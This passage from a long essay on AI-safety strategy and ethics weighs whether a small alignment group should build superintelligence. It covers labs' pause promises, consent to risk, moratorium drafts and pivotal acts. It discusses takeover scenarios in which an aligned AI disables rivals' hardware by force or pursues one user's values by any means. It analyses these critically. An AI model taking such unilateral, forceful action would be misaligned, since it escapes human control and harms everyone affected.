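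He was equally critical of the institute as an organisation. He thought it had few impressive endorsements and rarely tested itself against objective goals, and that its supporters too often blamed disagreement on other people being less rational. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered clearly in the institute's writing. Any group with a theory that outsiders find hard to follow could also start to blame disagreement on their being less rational.

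The discussion continued at a meeting in October 2013, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, and summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it". He added that MIRI did not have to build the AI itself. But he had little hope of handing useful results to an ordinary AI project that was nearly finished, because he thought builders had to plan for safety from the beginning.

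Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that more safety research would let builders add safety later. Dario Amodei, who would go on to lead Anthropic, doubted that an AI was necessarily dangerous just because nobody could understand how some of its parts worked. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about such parts if they only recognised images, but much less so about systems that made decisions or modified themselves. He did not believe that statistical tests could give even 90 percent confidence in a superintelligence. He argued that ten thousand successes in simulation are weak evidence about one trial in the real world, because the circumstances are different.

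### Why MIRI turned to a halt

By 2017 MIRI had settled on a more modest goal. It hoped some project would build a limited aligned AI, with just enough ability to end the immediate danger from other AIs, and leave humanity's larger choices for later. The project would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, ample resources and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its requirements. Kosoy's four conditions cover the theory and the rivals, but not the quality of the organisation that would build the AI.

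Kosoy and Yudkowsky have also disagreed in public about whether a limited AI is easier to align. Kosoy thinks that a person's utility function may have a fairly short mathematical definition, whereas doing a task "without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it sounds. Yudkowsky thinks it would be much harder to extract people's preferences reliably than to train an AI to accept correction.

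In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". It had kept much of that work private, so outsiders cannot easily judge why it failed. Three years later MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to slow AI down. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its researchers more than they expected, and politicians had listened to warnings about extinction.

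Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, noted that AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Like Wyeth, he also thought nobody could repair a failed first attempt. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research internationally, and its researchers later drafted an agreement for such a suspension.

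The organisation had therefore adopted a halt as its strategy, though its founder, Yudkowsky, had once called a halt impossible. It claimed only that its other plans had even less chance. A halt may be more practical than it seemed in 2008, because the largest AI projects need huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few governments could stop most of these projects. But if Byrnes is right that an ordinary computer will one day be enough for powerful AI, Yudkowsky's original objection would apply again.

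One MIRI staff member dissented from the change and argued that research was still what the organisation did best. An essay from outside MIRI, *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, notes that MIRI's leaders put the risk of catastrophe far higher than other experienced researchers do, including Christiano and Rohin Shah. It suggests that MIRI expects more foolish behaviour from people and institutions, while many of the others expect companies to build AIs that follow instructions and accept correction. MIRI's change is therefore weak evidence that no alignment theory can succeed. But MIRI did stop relying on its own research when the results disappointed it, even though it thought other builders were getting closer to powerful AI.

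### OpenAI and the promise to assist a rival

Sam Altman used the same argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, which later became public in a lawsuit between them. He thought that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and several colleagues founded OpenAI as a non-profit. They wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

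In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race that left no time for safety. It pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such a system first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

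This promise covers a case that Kosoy's conditions leave out, in which the rival about to finish building a powerful AI is another careful group. It would keep two such groups from pushing each other to hurry. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough to finishing, and it has never announced that one was, so the promise remains untested.

Other restraints at OpenAI proved weak. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The episode showed how hard it would be for a board to stop the company if staff and investors wanted to continue, although the board had not presented the dismissal as a dispute about the safety of a particular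 system.

OpenAI also promised, in July 2023, to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

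### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company calls its strategy a bet, and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also says that some safety research needs the most capable models, and that a leading company can influence its competitors and the law. It concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

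Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held back from releasing one until March 2023, several months after ChatGPT came out. Its later models competed for the lead, and some people in the field complained that it had promised never to push the frontier forward. They cite their memories of private conversations, and nobody has published a written promise of that kind.

Anthropic's promise to pause, by contrast, is well documented. It appeared in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous.

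| Version | When Anthropic would pause | What competitors could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle | It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | If a model crossed a danger threshold and the required safeguards were not ready | It might accept weaker safeguards if another developer had crossed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
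| February 2026 | Only if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant | A close competitor removes the commitment |

The early promise was tested once, in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It applied its stricter safeguards and released the model, as the policy allowed. No publicly known case required Anthropic to stop for lack of safeguards before it dropped the general promise.

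Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The 2024 exception rested on similar reasoning, so the 2026 change was less abrupt than it looked. But the leading American companies are so closely matched that a promise to pause only when well ahead means very little. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did in November 2026.

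Kosoy's position is similar to the 2026 policy, but she never made the stronger promise, so she has not broken one. Both positions restrict a developer less when a competitor is close, which is also when the developer is most tempted to take risks.

### Safe Superintelligence and Conjecture

Ilya Sutskever, the other leader of OpenAI's disbanded team, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to make a safe superintelligence their only product and sell nothing before it, so that customers could not rush them. They promised to advance its abilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Investors had put in about $3 billion by the spring of 2025.

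The company is the nearest commercial equivalent of a group like CORAL, but it has published no theory that outsiders could check. It also hasn't explained how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if safety fell behind, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise. The company has already softened its original plan. In November 2025 Sutskever said he saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people need to see a powerful AI to understand what is coming.

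Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in 2022, took the opposite course. Leahy wants to build useful systems out of ordinary code and small, bounded pieces of machine learning, so that engineers can follow a system's reasoning and predict what it will do. He thinks they should not build a design if they can't be sure how it will behave. He presents this approach as a way to stay below superintelligence, and has said that building superintelligence properly might take 200 years and an unlimited budget.

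Conjecture thus had a clearer reason to stop than the other companies did. There is no public sign that the company ever came close enough to the limit to test it, and Leahy has said that he cannot afford the computers to train his own large models. One critic of his plan worried that talented people would spend years on careful systems while somebody else finished a reckless one. Yudkowsky's card game illustrates the same problem, and Leahy largely agrees with the critic. He says that safe engineering is useless unless governments also stop the reckless builders, and a sister organisation, ControlAI, campaigns for that. He rejects the idea that a safety group should secretly build an aligned AI and use it to stop everyone else.

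### Did the newcomers speed up the race?

Some of the best evidence that Eliezer Yudkowsky's work sped up AI development comes from Sam Altman. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind to raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the connections he described were real. For example, DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the annual conference of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

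The laboratories had a more direct effect. In 2020 OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, showed that language models improve predictably with more computation, which gave companies a reason to spend more. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others had earlier developed a way to train AI on human judgements, intending it to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT pleasant to talk to. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". Google released a competing chatbot within four months and then merged its two main AI laboratories.

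We can only infer how much time the world lost because of ChatGPT. Google already had similar chatbots and had chosen not to release them, so ChatGPT clearly affected when products came out. It is harder to tell how much it sped up the underlying research. Chips were getting cheaper and investors were already interested, so another company would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually.

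There is also evidence that the newcomers made frontier AI safer. Within eight months of Anthropic introducing its scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have published research on deception and on interpreting models' inner workings, and in 2025 they tested each other's systems. Both held back or delayed models in 2026. Some of this would presumably have happened without the two companies, since governments were asking for safety plans by the end of 2023. Companies also later weakened the policies that had spread first.

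Karnofsky's career illustrates the case for joining in. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he then led, gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly to gain influence over its approach to safety, and he took a seat on the board. He joined Anthropic in 2025. We can't know how the past decade would have gone without such efforts. The available evidence makes it fairly clear that the newcomers brought powerful products to market sooner, but less clear that they made the eventual arrival of superintelligence safer. Their safety research could still make their overall effect positive if it works on much more capable systems.

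The number of competitors has grown partly because people worried about AI did not trust the existing ones. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as an alternative to Google, and people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Each departure may have been reasonable, and founders rarely publish all their motives. But the result was at least three more well-funded projects, and none of them has closed to help another. Individual researchers have been more willing to join another project. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic soon after he resigned from OpenAI.

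### How a theory-first group differs

A group like CORAL can work for years without customers, so it has no reason to release a half-understood system for revenue. Its mathematics is also less likely than a successful product to help competitors. MIRI's history shows that such a group can still speed up competitors' work by persuading ambitious people that superintelligence is possible and important.

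Commercial laboratories learn more from experience than theorists do. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch their systems misbehave and try to correct them, whereas a theorist can remain confident for a long time without meeting a result that forces a change of mind. But MIRI could abandon its research plan without disappointing investors or withdrawing a product that millions of people used. Its decision is encouraging, but CORAL's would be harder if it had a finished theory, a working prototype and a rival close behind.

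The difference would also shrink once a theory-first group began to build. OpenAI started as a non-profit that promised to put humanity first, but within four years it was seeking outside investors because it could not otherwise pay for computers. If CORAL had to do the same, its investors might want a say in when to stop.

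## May a group take this risk for people who have not agreed to it?

Anyone CORAL asked for money could read its plans and refuse, but the people its AI might kill would have no such choice, and most would never have heard of the group. Building the AI might wrong them even if it improved their chances of survival.

### A right not to be put at risk

Any workable morality has to allow some risk to other people. Someone who drives to work slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Nobody could drive if that right had no exceptions. But if any large enough total benefit could override it, a few people might have to live with serious danger for everyone else's convenience.

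Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this standard, because pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and every driver must follow the same traffic laws.

CORAL might show that its plan works to everyone's advantage if a rival's system would otherwise kill them, but it would be harder to show that the plan is equitable. In 2007 Hansson and Hélène Hermansson suggested asking who bears any given risk, who benefits from it and who decides to take it. In a COSI project, everyone would bear the risk, two researchers would decide, and the benefits would go wherever the system's user wanted. Kosoy's published design has one user. The benefits might spread widely if that person cared about everybody, but the rest of humanity would depend on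 their goodwill.

No rules govern who may build a superintelligence, so CORAL can't yet claim that its project is part of an equitable system. A moratorium with fair rules for lifting it could become such a system.

### Is deployment an act of aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay from spring 2023, argues that most people could reasonably see even a well-aligned AI as an attack on them, partly because of the danger to their lives. It compares the builder to someone who grabs a short-sighted person in an alley, drugs them and gives them laser eye surgery. Even if the patient wakes up with perfect sight, someone else has taken away their choice.

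The other reason applies only if alignment works. A powerful AI that faithfully served its creator's values would give those values a huge advantage, and people with different values would lose. The creator might be an authoritarian state, a company, an ideologue, or a well-meaning person with blind spots. The essay also suggests that an AI that obeys one person and ignores everyone else might be simpler to specify than one that respects everybody's wishes, which would make the task easier for the worst builders.

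The essay uses a thought experiment to show how much opposition there might be. A builder has a finished, aligned AI and a button that launches it. All eight billion people come in one by one, hear a calm explanation and receive a gun. They can stop the launch only by shooting the builder. The essay's guess is that the builder would be dead before the hundredth visitor.

That outcome is more likely than not even if only 0.7 percent of people would shoot, so the example effectively gives a tiny minority a veto. A launch that 99 percent of people welcomed would almost certainly fail. But far more people would object to a launch than would kill a stranger to prevent it, so the example can't show that most people would agree either.

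The essay warns, more practically, that a state expecting to live under somebody else's AI might bomb the data centre first, no matter how well the builders had solved alignment. The essay therefore recommends specialised tools, with people setting all the goals.

An early commenter objected that the same argument would make industrialisation an act of aggression. They thought technical progress had done a great deal of good, and that customers would choose an AI that did what they wanted over one that served only its maker. The essay's author replied that earlier tools had left the decisions to people, and that an army of aligned AIs, unlike a human army, cannot mutiny.

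The comparison with industrialisation is fairly good if many companies sell AIs of similar ability, but much depends on how quickly one system gains power over the others. CORAL would be building a superintelligence to finish before its rivals, and a single system that determined the future would be much closer to what the essay describes.

### Holding back is risky too

The person in the alley was only short-sighted. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

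His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold changes a lot with the size of the benefit and with how long a person would have lived anyway. The first two rows below use Bostrom's assumptions, and the others apply the same formula to a young and an old person.

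| Years left without the AI | Years left if the launch succeeds | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 5 | 60 | 92% |
| 60 | 60 | 0% |

If the medical benefits were modest, the old would have good reason to accept a risk that the young should refuse, and an average across both groups would not show that conflict.

The 97 percent figure would also justify launching in cases where Kosoy would not. It comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so by that standard a COSI system with a 50 percent chance of disaster would be worth launching even if CORAL had no rivals. In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is better in many cases to wait while safety research makes progress, but usually for less than ten years. Kosoy's condition that a rival must be about to finish is more cautious than Bostrom's simple model.

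In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. When he posted the paper on a forum, he stressed that a full answer would have to include other important factors.

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked the paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. They also care about things that life expectancy leaves out, such as the people who will live after them. A defender of the paper could answer that these people are confused about what they want. Häggström calls that paternalism, and objects to it when it could mean accepting a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

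### What would count as consent?

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He asks for informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, which is more demanding than the public support the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. A majority still can't consent on behalf of the people who voted no. But humanity shares one outcome, and a minority that insisted on doing nothing would also impose a risk on everyone else.

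The emergency exception to medical consent fits CORAL badly, though CORAL could argue that it would have no time to ask. The exception lets doctors operate on an unconscious patient if delay would be dangerous and they know of no refusal. But people can answer questions now, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll most Americans wanted builders to wait for scientists to agree on safety.

That poll did not cover the case where an unaligned system is about to arrive anyway, in which people might well choose differently. If someone believed that a rival's system had a 90 percent chance of killing them and COSI had a 50 percent chance, self-interest alone would lead them to choose COSI. This is the best argument from consent in CORAL's favour, but it relies on what people would say rather than anything they have said. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin famously objected to such reasoning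 in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

A hypothetical agreement can still show that a plan is reasonable from each person's point of view. But CORAL would supply the 50 and 90 percent figures here, and people would agree only if they accepted both. A heart patient can't check the surgeon's reasoning either, but licensing boards, published death rates and second opinions make it sensible to trust a surgeon, and COSI has no equivalent of these yet.

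### If we do not, someone worse will

Bernard Williams examined a version of CORAL's argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the work will continue without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue it with much more zeal.

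A utilitarian should tell George to take the job, since his family would benefit and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that were true, anyone with bad enough intentions could force George to give up the convictions that make his life his own.

An important difference between George's case and CORAL's is that the laboratory has only one vacancy, so George keeps the keener chemist out just by accepting the job. If CORAL started to build, it would only add a second project, unless it finished first and its system then stopped the other project. Williams also tells his readers what the other chemist would do, whereas CORAL would have to guess how its rivals' system would turn out.

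George would also be acting against his own convictions, while Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligence based on COSI. She would be using "someone worse will" to justify something she already wants to do, which is a reason to check the argument more carefully. A closer match for George would be a security engineer who thought nobody should build superintelligence but was asked by CORAL for help.

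Williams's other example, Jim, resembles CORAL's situation more. Jim comes across a captain who is about to have twenty innocent people shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should, though not as obviously as a utilitarian would claim. Jim wouldn't be creating the danger, and the people he might kill are the people he is trying to save. But the prisoners understand the offer and are begging Jim to accept it, while nobody has begged CORAL to take its risk.

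Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) deals with excuses of this kind more generally. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager can notice, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that people should count their share of a harm even when it is too small to notice.

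The same applies to small AI groups. Suppose fifty of them start building, and each lowers the chance of a worldwide halt by 0.2 percentage points. Each could truthfully say that its own effect was negligible, but together they would have lowered the chance by 10 points.

Glover took more seriously the excuse that somebody else would do the same thing. If so, refusing may save nobody, and he thought a person who refused anyway could be giving too much weight to keeping their hands clean. But he also wanted people to count side effects, since one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse. CORAL's direct influence on the race is tiny, so the example it sets for other careful groups could be one of the larger effects of its choice.

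### How three moral views would judge the plan

Suppose a halt is impossible, the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of turning out well, and COSI's system, CORAL, has a 50 percent chance and would be finished first. If the two chances are independent, there is a 45 percent chance that CORAL saves people whom the rival's system would have killed, and a 5 percent chance that it kills people who would have survived.

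A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would subtract one figure from the other and tell CORAL to build. Consent would matter mainly because people who had not agreed might resist, and because asking them could expose mistakes. Consequentialists would disagree more with one another if a halt were possible. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, provided future generations count.

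A rights theorist would pay more attention to the 5 percent, because CORAL would have killed anyone COSI killed, whereas it would have failed to save anyone the rival's system killed. Many rights theorists would let someone steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, because the tram is already a threat, but CORAL would be creating a new one. A strict rights theorist would tell CORAL not to build COSI, whatever its rivals did.

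A more moderate rights theorist could reply that the plan sacrifices nobody for anyone else, because the same people face both dangers and each person's chance of survival rises from 10 to 50 percent. This makes the plan easier to defend than killing one person to save five. But the reply covers only survival, and doesn't entitle CORAL to decide whose values the system will serve. A moderate rights theorist should therefore object strongly to a design with a single user, even while accepting the risk of death.

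Someone who shares Williams's concern for integrity would accept that a researcher who believes building superintelligence is wrong may refuse to help, even if helping would lead to a better expected outcome and somebody worse takes the job. But integrity would not justify building it. Williams was defending people against demands to give up their deepest commitments, and that defence does not allow them to endanger others in pursuit of those commitments.

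### An aligned AI still has to deal with the unaligned one

All of these judgements assume that COSI would protect people from the rival's system. If it couldn't, people would need both systems to turn out well. With the figures above, the chance of a good outcome would then be 5 percent, half of what it would have been if CORAL had stayed out. Building COSI improves the odds only if an aligned COSI system has more than an 11 percent chance of stopping or withstanding an unaligned rival. That threshold rises to 26 percent if COSI's chance of being aligned is 30 percent.

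So if CORAL argues that it should build a powerful AI because someone worse will build one, it is also committed to doing something about that other builder. For example, the "AI defense system" in Kosoy's 2023 plan might have to disable other people's machines.

Alignment researchers call a step of this kind a pivotal act. *Pivotal acts means something specific* strictly defines the term as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. People usually mean using an aligned AI to prevent anyone from building an unaligned one.

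*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that nothing milder than such an act will work. In his view, a company that builds a safe AI and leaves its competitors alone only delays the disaster until one of them finishes its own. He argues that any AI weak enough to be safe without good alignment is too weak to stop them. His example of a strong enough act is burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI systems.

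Seth Herd reaches a similar conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects the first powerful AIs to follow their owners' orders. If many owners had AIs that could improve themselves, the first to attack would probably win, and the least scrupulous owner would be the most likely to attack first. But if AI advances gradually, a pivotal act would require hacking rival projects and then watching everyone for new ones, and it could fail or start a nuclear war.

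One reader saw a contradiction in this, arguing that if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because winning means being able to stop everyone else. Herd answered that such an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that decent people are likely to put it off.

### Should a group plan to do it?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that somebody has to stop it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that an AI laboratory should not plan to stop unsafe AI by force, whether through hacking, sabotage, mass media campaigns or threats.

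He thinks much of the harm would come before the laboratory did anything. Outsiders wouldn't trust it. It would have to hire people willing to attack other companies, and they might not trust each other either. Competitors who learned of the plan through departing staff would fear for their property and even their safety, and would hurry to finish first. If the laboratory built a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. They might also be wrong about whether the AI was aligned, and finding out through a worldwide attack would be terrible.

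Critch would let humanity develop ways to shut down dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI laboratories to plan this. He thinks a company will probably develop surprising abilities before it has a fully general AI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he suggests that several states and companies could each build part of a worldwide defence, including devices that would use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AIs.

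Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another critic said that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. This critic thought people favour pivotal acts because they have much less hope than Critch of persuading institutions to act, not because they have made a logical error.

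Events since 2022 give each side some support. AI companies have shown governments alarming abilities, and the United States and China have begun to talk about the risks but have not agreed to any limits. Critch's approach is therefore slower than he might have hoped, but still possible.

Other researchers doubt that safety usually comes from one decisive act. A participant in the discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific* objected that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. An opponent answered that nobody can tell from such a general rule whether AI is an exception, and that if it is, people who rely too much on the rule will die. The first participant then said that commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but that engineers make nuclear power stations safe with many layers of protection. The same discussion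 includes a warning that delaying dangerous AI by six years is pivotal only if somebody has a plan that will work within that time.

A safe AI might also protect people without attacking anyone. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested that it could develop vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach agreements, but conceded that a careful project might fall behind less cautious ones. Such defence would be much easier to justify to people who hadn't consented. But it would fail if defending against a hostile superintelligence is far harder than attacking with one, and nobody knows whether it is.

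CORAL's chosen design makes it hard for the group to promise such restraint, because a COSI system would pursue its user's values by whatever means worked best. CORAL could sincerely renounce pivotal acts and still build a system that carried one out. Any government or company that understood the design would therefore have much the same reason to fear CORAL as if the group had announced an attack.

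## What can a group do between waiting for consensus and going ahead alone?

CORAL could submit to a moratorium, publish its theory for others to attack, let outsiders stop the build, hand the theory to a larger organisation, or build something much weaker than a superintelligence. These options are mostly compatible. CORAL has already promised to submit to a moratorium and has begun publishing its theory.

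### A moratorium that binds the group too

How much a moratorium would cost CORAL depends on its terms, and two detailed proposals differ a great deal.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations. Anyone could use up to 10²² operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give approval on site, and developers could use only techniques on an official list. Larger runs would be illegal.

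At the rental prices used earlier, 10²² operations cost about 14,000 dollars, so these limits would leave CORAL plenty of room for small experiments. They might also allow something dangerous, since Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of a new kind would take 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of what the draft allows without supervision. The drafters admit that the agreement would not be robust if such methods succeeded, which is one reason they also restrict research.

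The research rules could severely restrict CORAL's work. Officials would classify work that materially advances towards superintelligence as either controlled, which means they monitor it, or prohibited. This would apply to every approach to AI, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Officials would probably prohibit an algorithm for COSI, since CORAL hopes to build a superintelligence with it, but they might only monitor the proofs about regret bounds. CORAL could ask them which work is prohibited, or ask them to prohibit less, but Kosoy might have to stop giving some of her lectures in the meantime.

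The halt could last for decades. *An International Agreement* suggests several conditions for ending it, including a record of solving alignment problems over years, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a development project under global monitoring. Kosoy would therefore be waiting for the kind of consensus she expects will never come, and somebody else would probably build the AI. But the treaty's conditions require progress in alignment research, so CORAL could reasonably support it and ask for a licence to continue working on its theory.

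The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, proposes a slower approach to superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In their scenario, government action delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote parts of the plan, describes how the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and raise a ceiling on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human minds and put those AIs to work on alignment. In the best case, researchers would then replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove things about, which CORAL also wants.

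Plan A would be much better for a small group. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the same team, anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and get the same access to frontier AI as a company's own researchers. CORAL could try its interpretability tools on the most capable models. In return, the public could look up almost anything the group did there.

| What CORAL might want to do | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
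|---|---|---|
| Work on theory | Allowed unless officials prohibit it | Allowed |
| Train small models | Free up to 10²² operations | Allowed, with public records in the research data centres |
| Train larger models | With approval up to 10²⁴, using listed techniques | Allowed below the shared capability ceiling |
| Build a superintelligence | Only after the halt ends, possibly decades later | Around 2040, if alignment is solved |

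*Introducing Plan A* keeps the delay short in the expectation that any agreement will eventually collapse, and cites New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in 2026, as an example. It also estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project could use those to reach runaway self-improvement in somewhat more than a decade.

Both proposals are weak on small groups. In the discussion of Plan A, one reader complained that the plan does too little about research that might produce a far more efficient learning algorithm. Another agreed that the plan largely discounts this possibility but thought it was right to do so, because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power.

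Neither agreement exists, and MIRI's drafters concede that the political will is missing. Until that changes, Kosoy's promise doesn't restrict CORAL. CORAL could give the promise some effect now by voluntarily keeping to the draft's limits and seeking outside approval for any run above 10²² operations. This would hardly limit its work while COSI has no algorithm.

### Publishing the theory, or keeping parts of it secret

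Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argued against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If a company hides its most powerful AI, a few insiders have to judge whether it is aligned, and most of the world's experts can't correct them. Those insiders also gain power over everyone else before anyone can object. He was writing about large companies, but a secretive group of two would have even fewer people to notice a mistake.

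The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make nearly all frontier research public by law, mainly to improve scrutiny of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. At present, the companies that government officials are trying to regulate employ all the experts who know the latest systems. If anyone could read the evidence, outsiders would catch more errors.

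Compulsory openness would also remove a reason to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, for example, but each company is tempted to explore unreadable methods in case a competitor gets there first. A company that had to share its results immediately would gain nothing by getting there first. But this benefit depends on everyone publishing. If CORAL publishes alone, careless builders can use its work while keeping their own secret.

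The reader who worried about efficient algorithms wanted the opposite policy, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. They pointed out that Google gave away the transformer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then built their success on it. One of the planners replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases, but was open to them if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm.

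Secrecy would probably protect less of CORAL's work than its two members might hope. The transparency plan estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under full openness. If researchers worked inside secure sites but could go home, 47 percent would still leak, because people remember what they have learned. A project could get this down to about 14 percent only by keeping researchers inside and cutting off communication, and CORAL's members can't live in a sealed data centre. The planners call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts.

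Withholding a specific result can help. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was less pure, got discouraging results and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

CORAL could make a similar distinction. It should publish its definitions of an agent and a user in full, because an error in them would be the most dangerous and they would help a careless builder very little. An efficient learning algorithm would help such a builder far more, so CORAL should show it only to reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. Some results will be hard to sort, since a regret bound can suggest how to write an algorithm.

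Publishing the theory doesn't answer the complaint that outsiders can't check it unless some of them try. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* suggests that very few currently can. Prizes might help. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for ideas on how to make a model report what it really knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out 274,000 dollars, though nobody solved the problem. The payout is about two thirds of CORAL's yearly spending, and CORAL would also have to teach people its notation before they could compete.

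### Letting named outsiders stop the build

Critics can find a serious flaw in a published theory and still have no power over what its authors do, but CORAL could give them some power.

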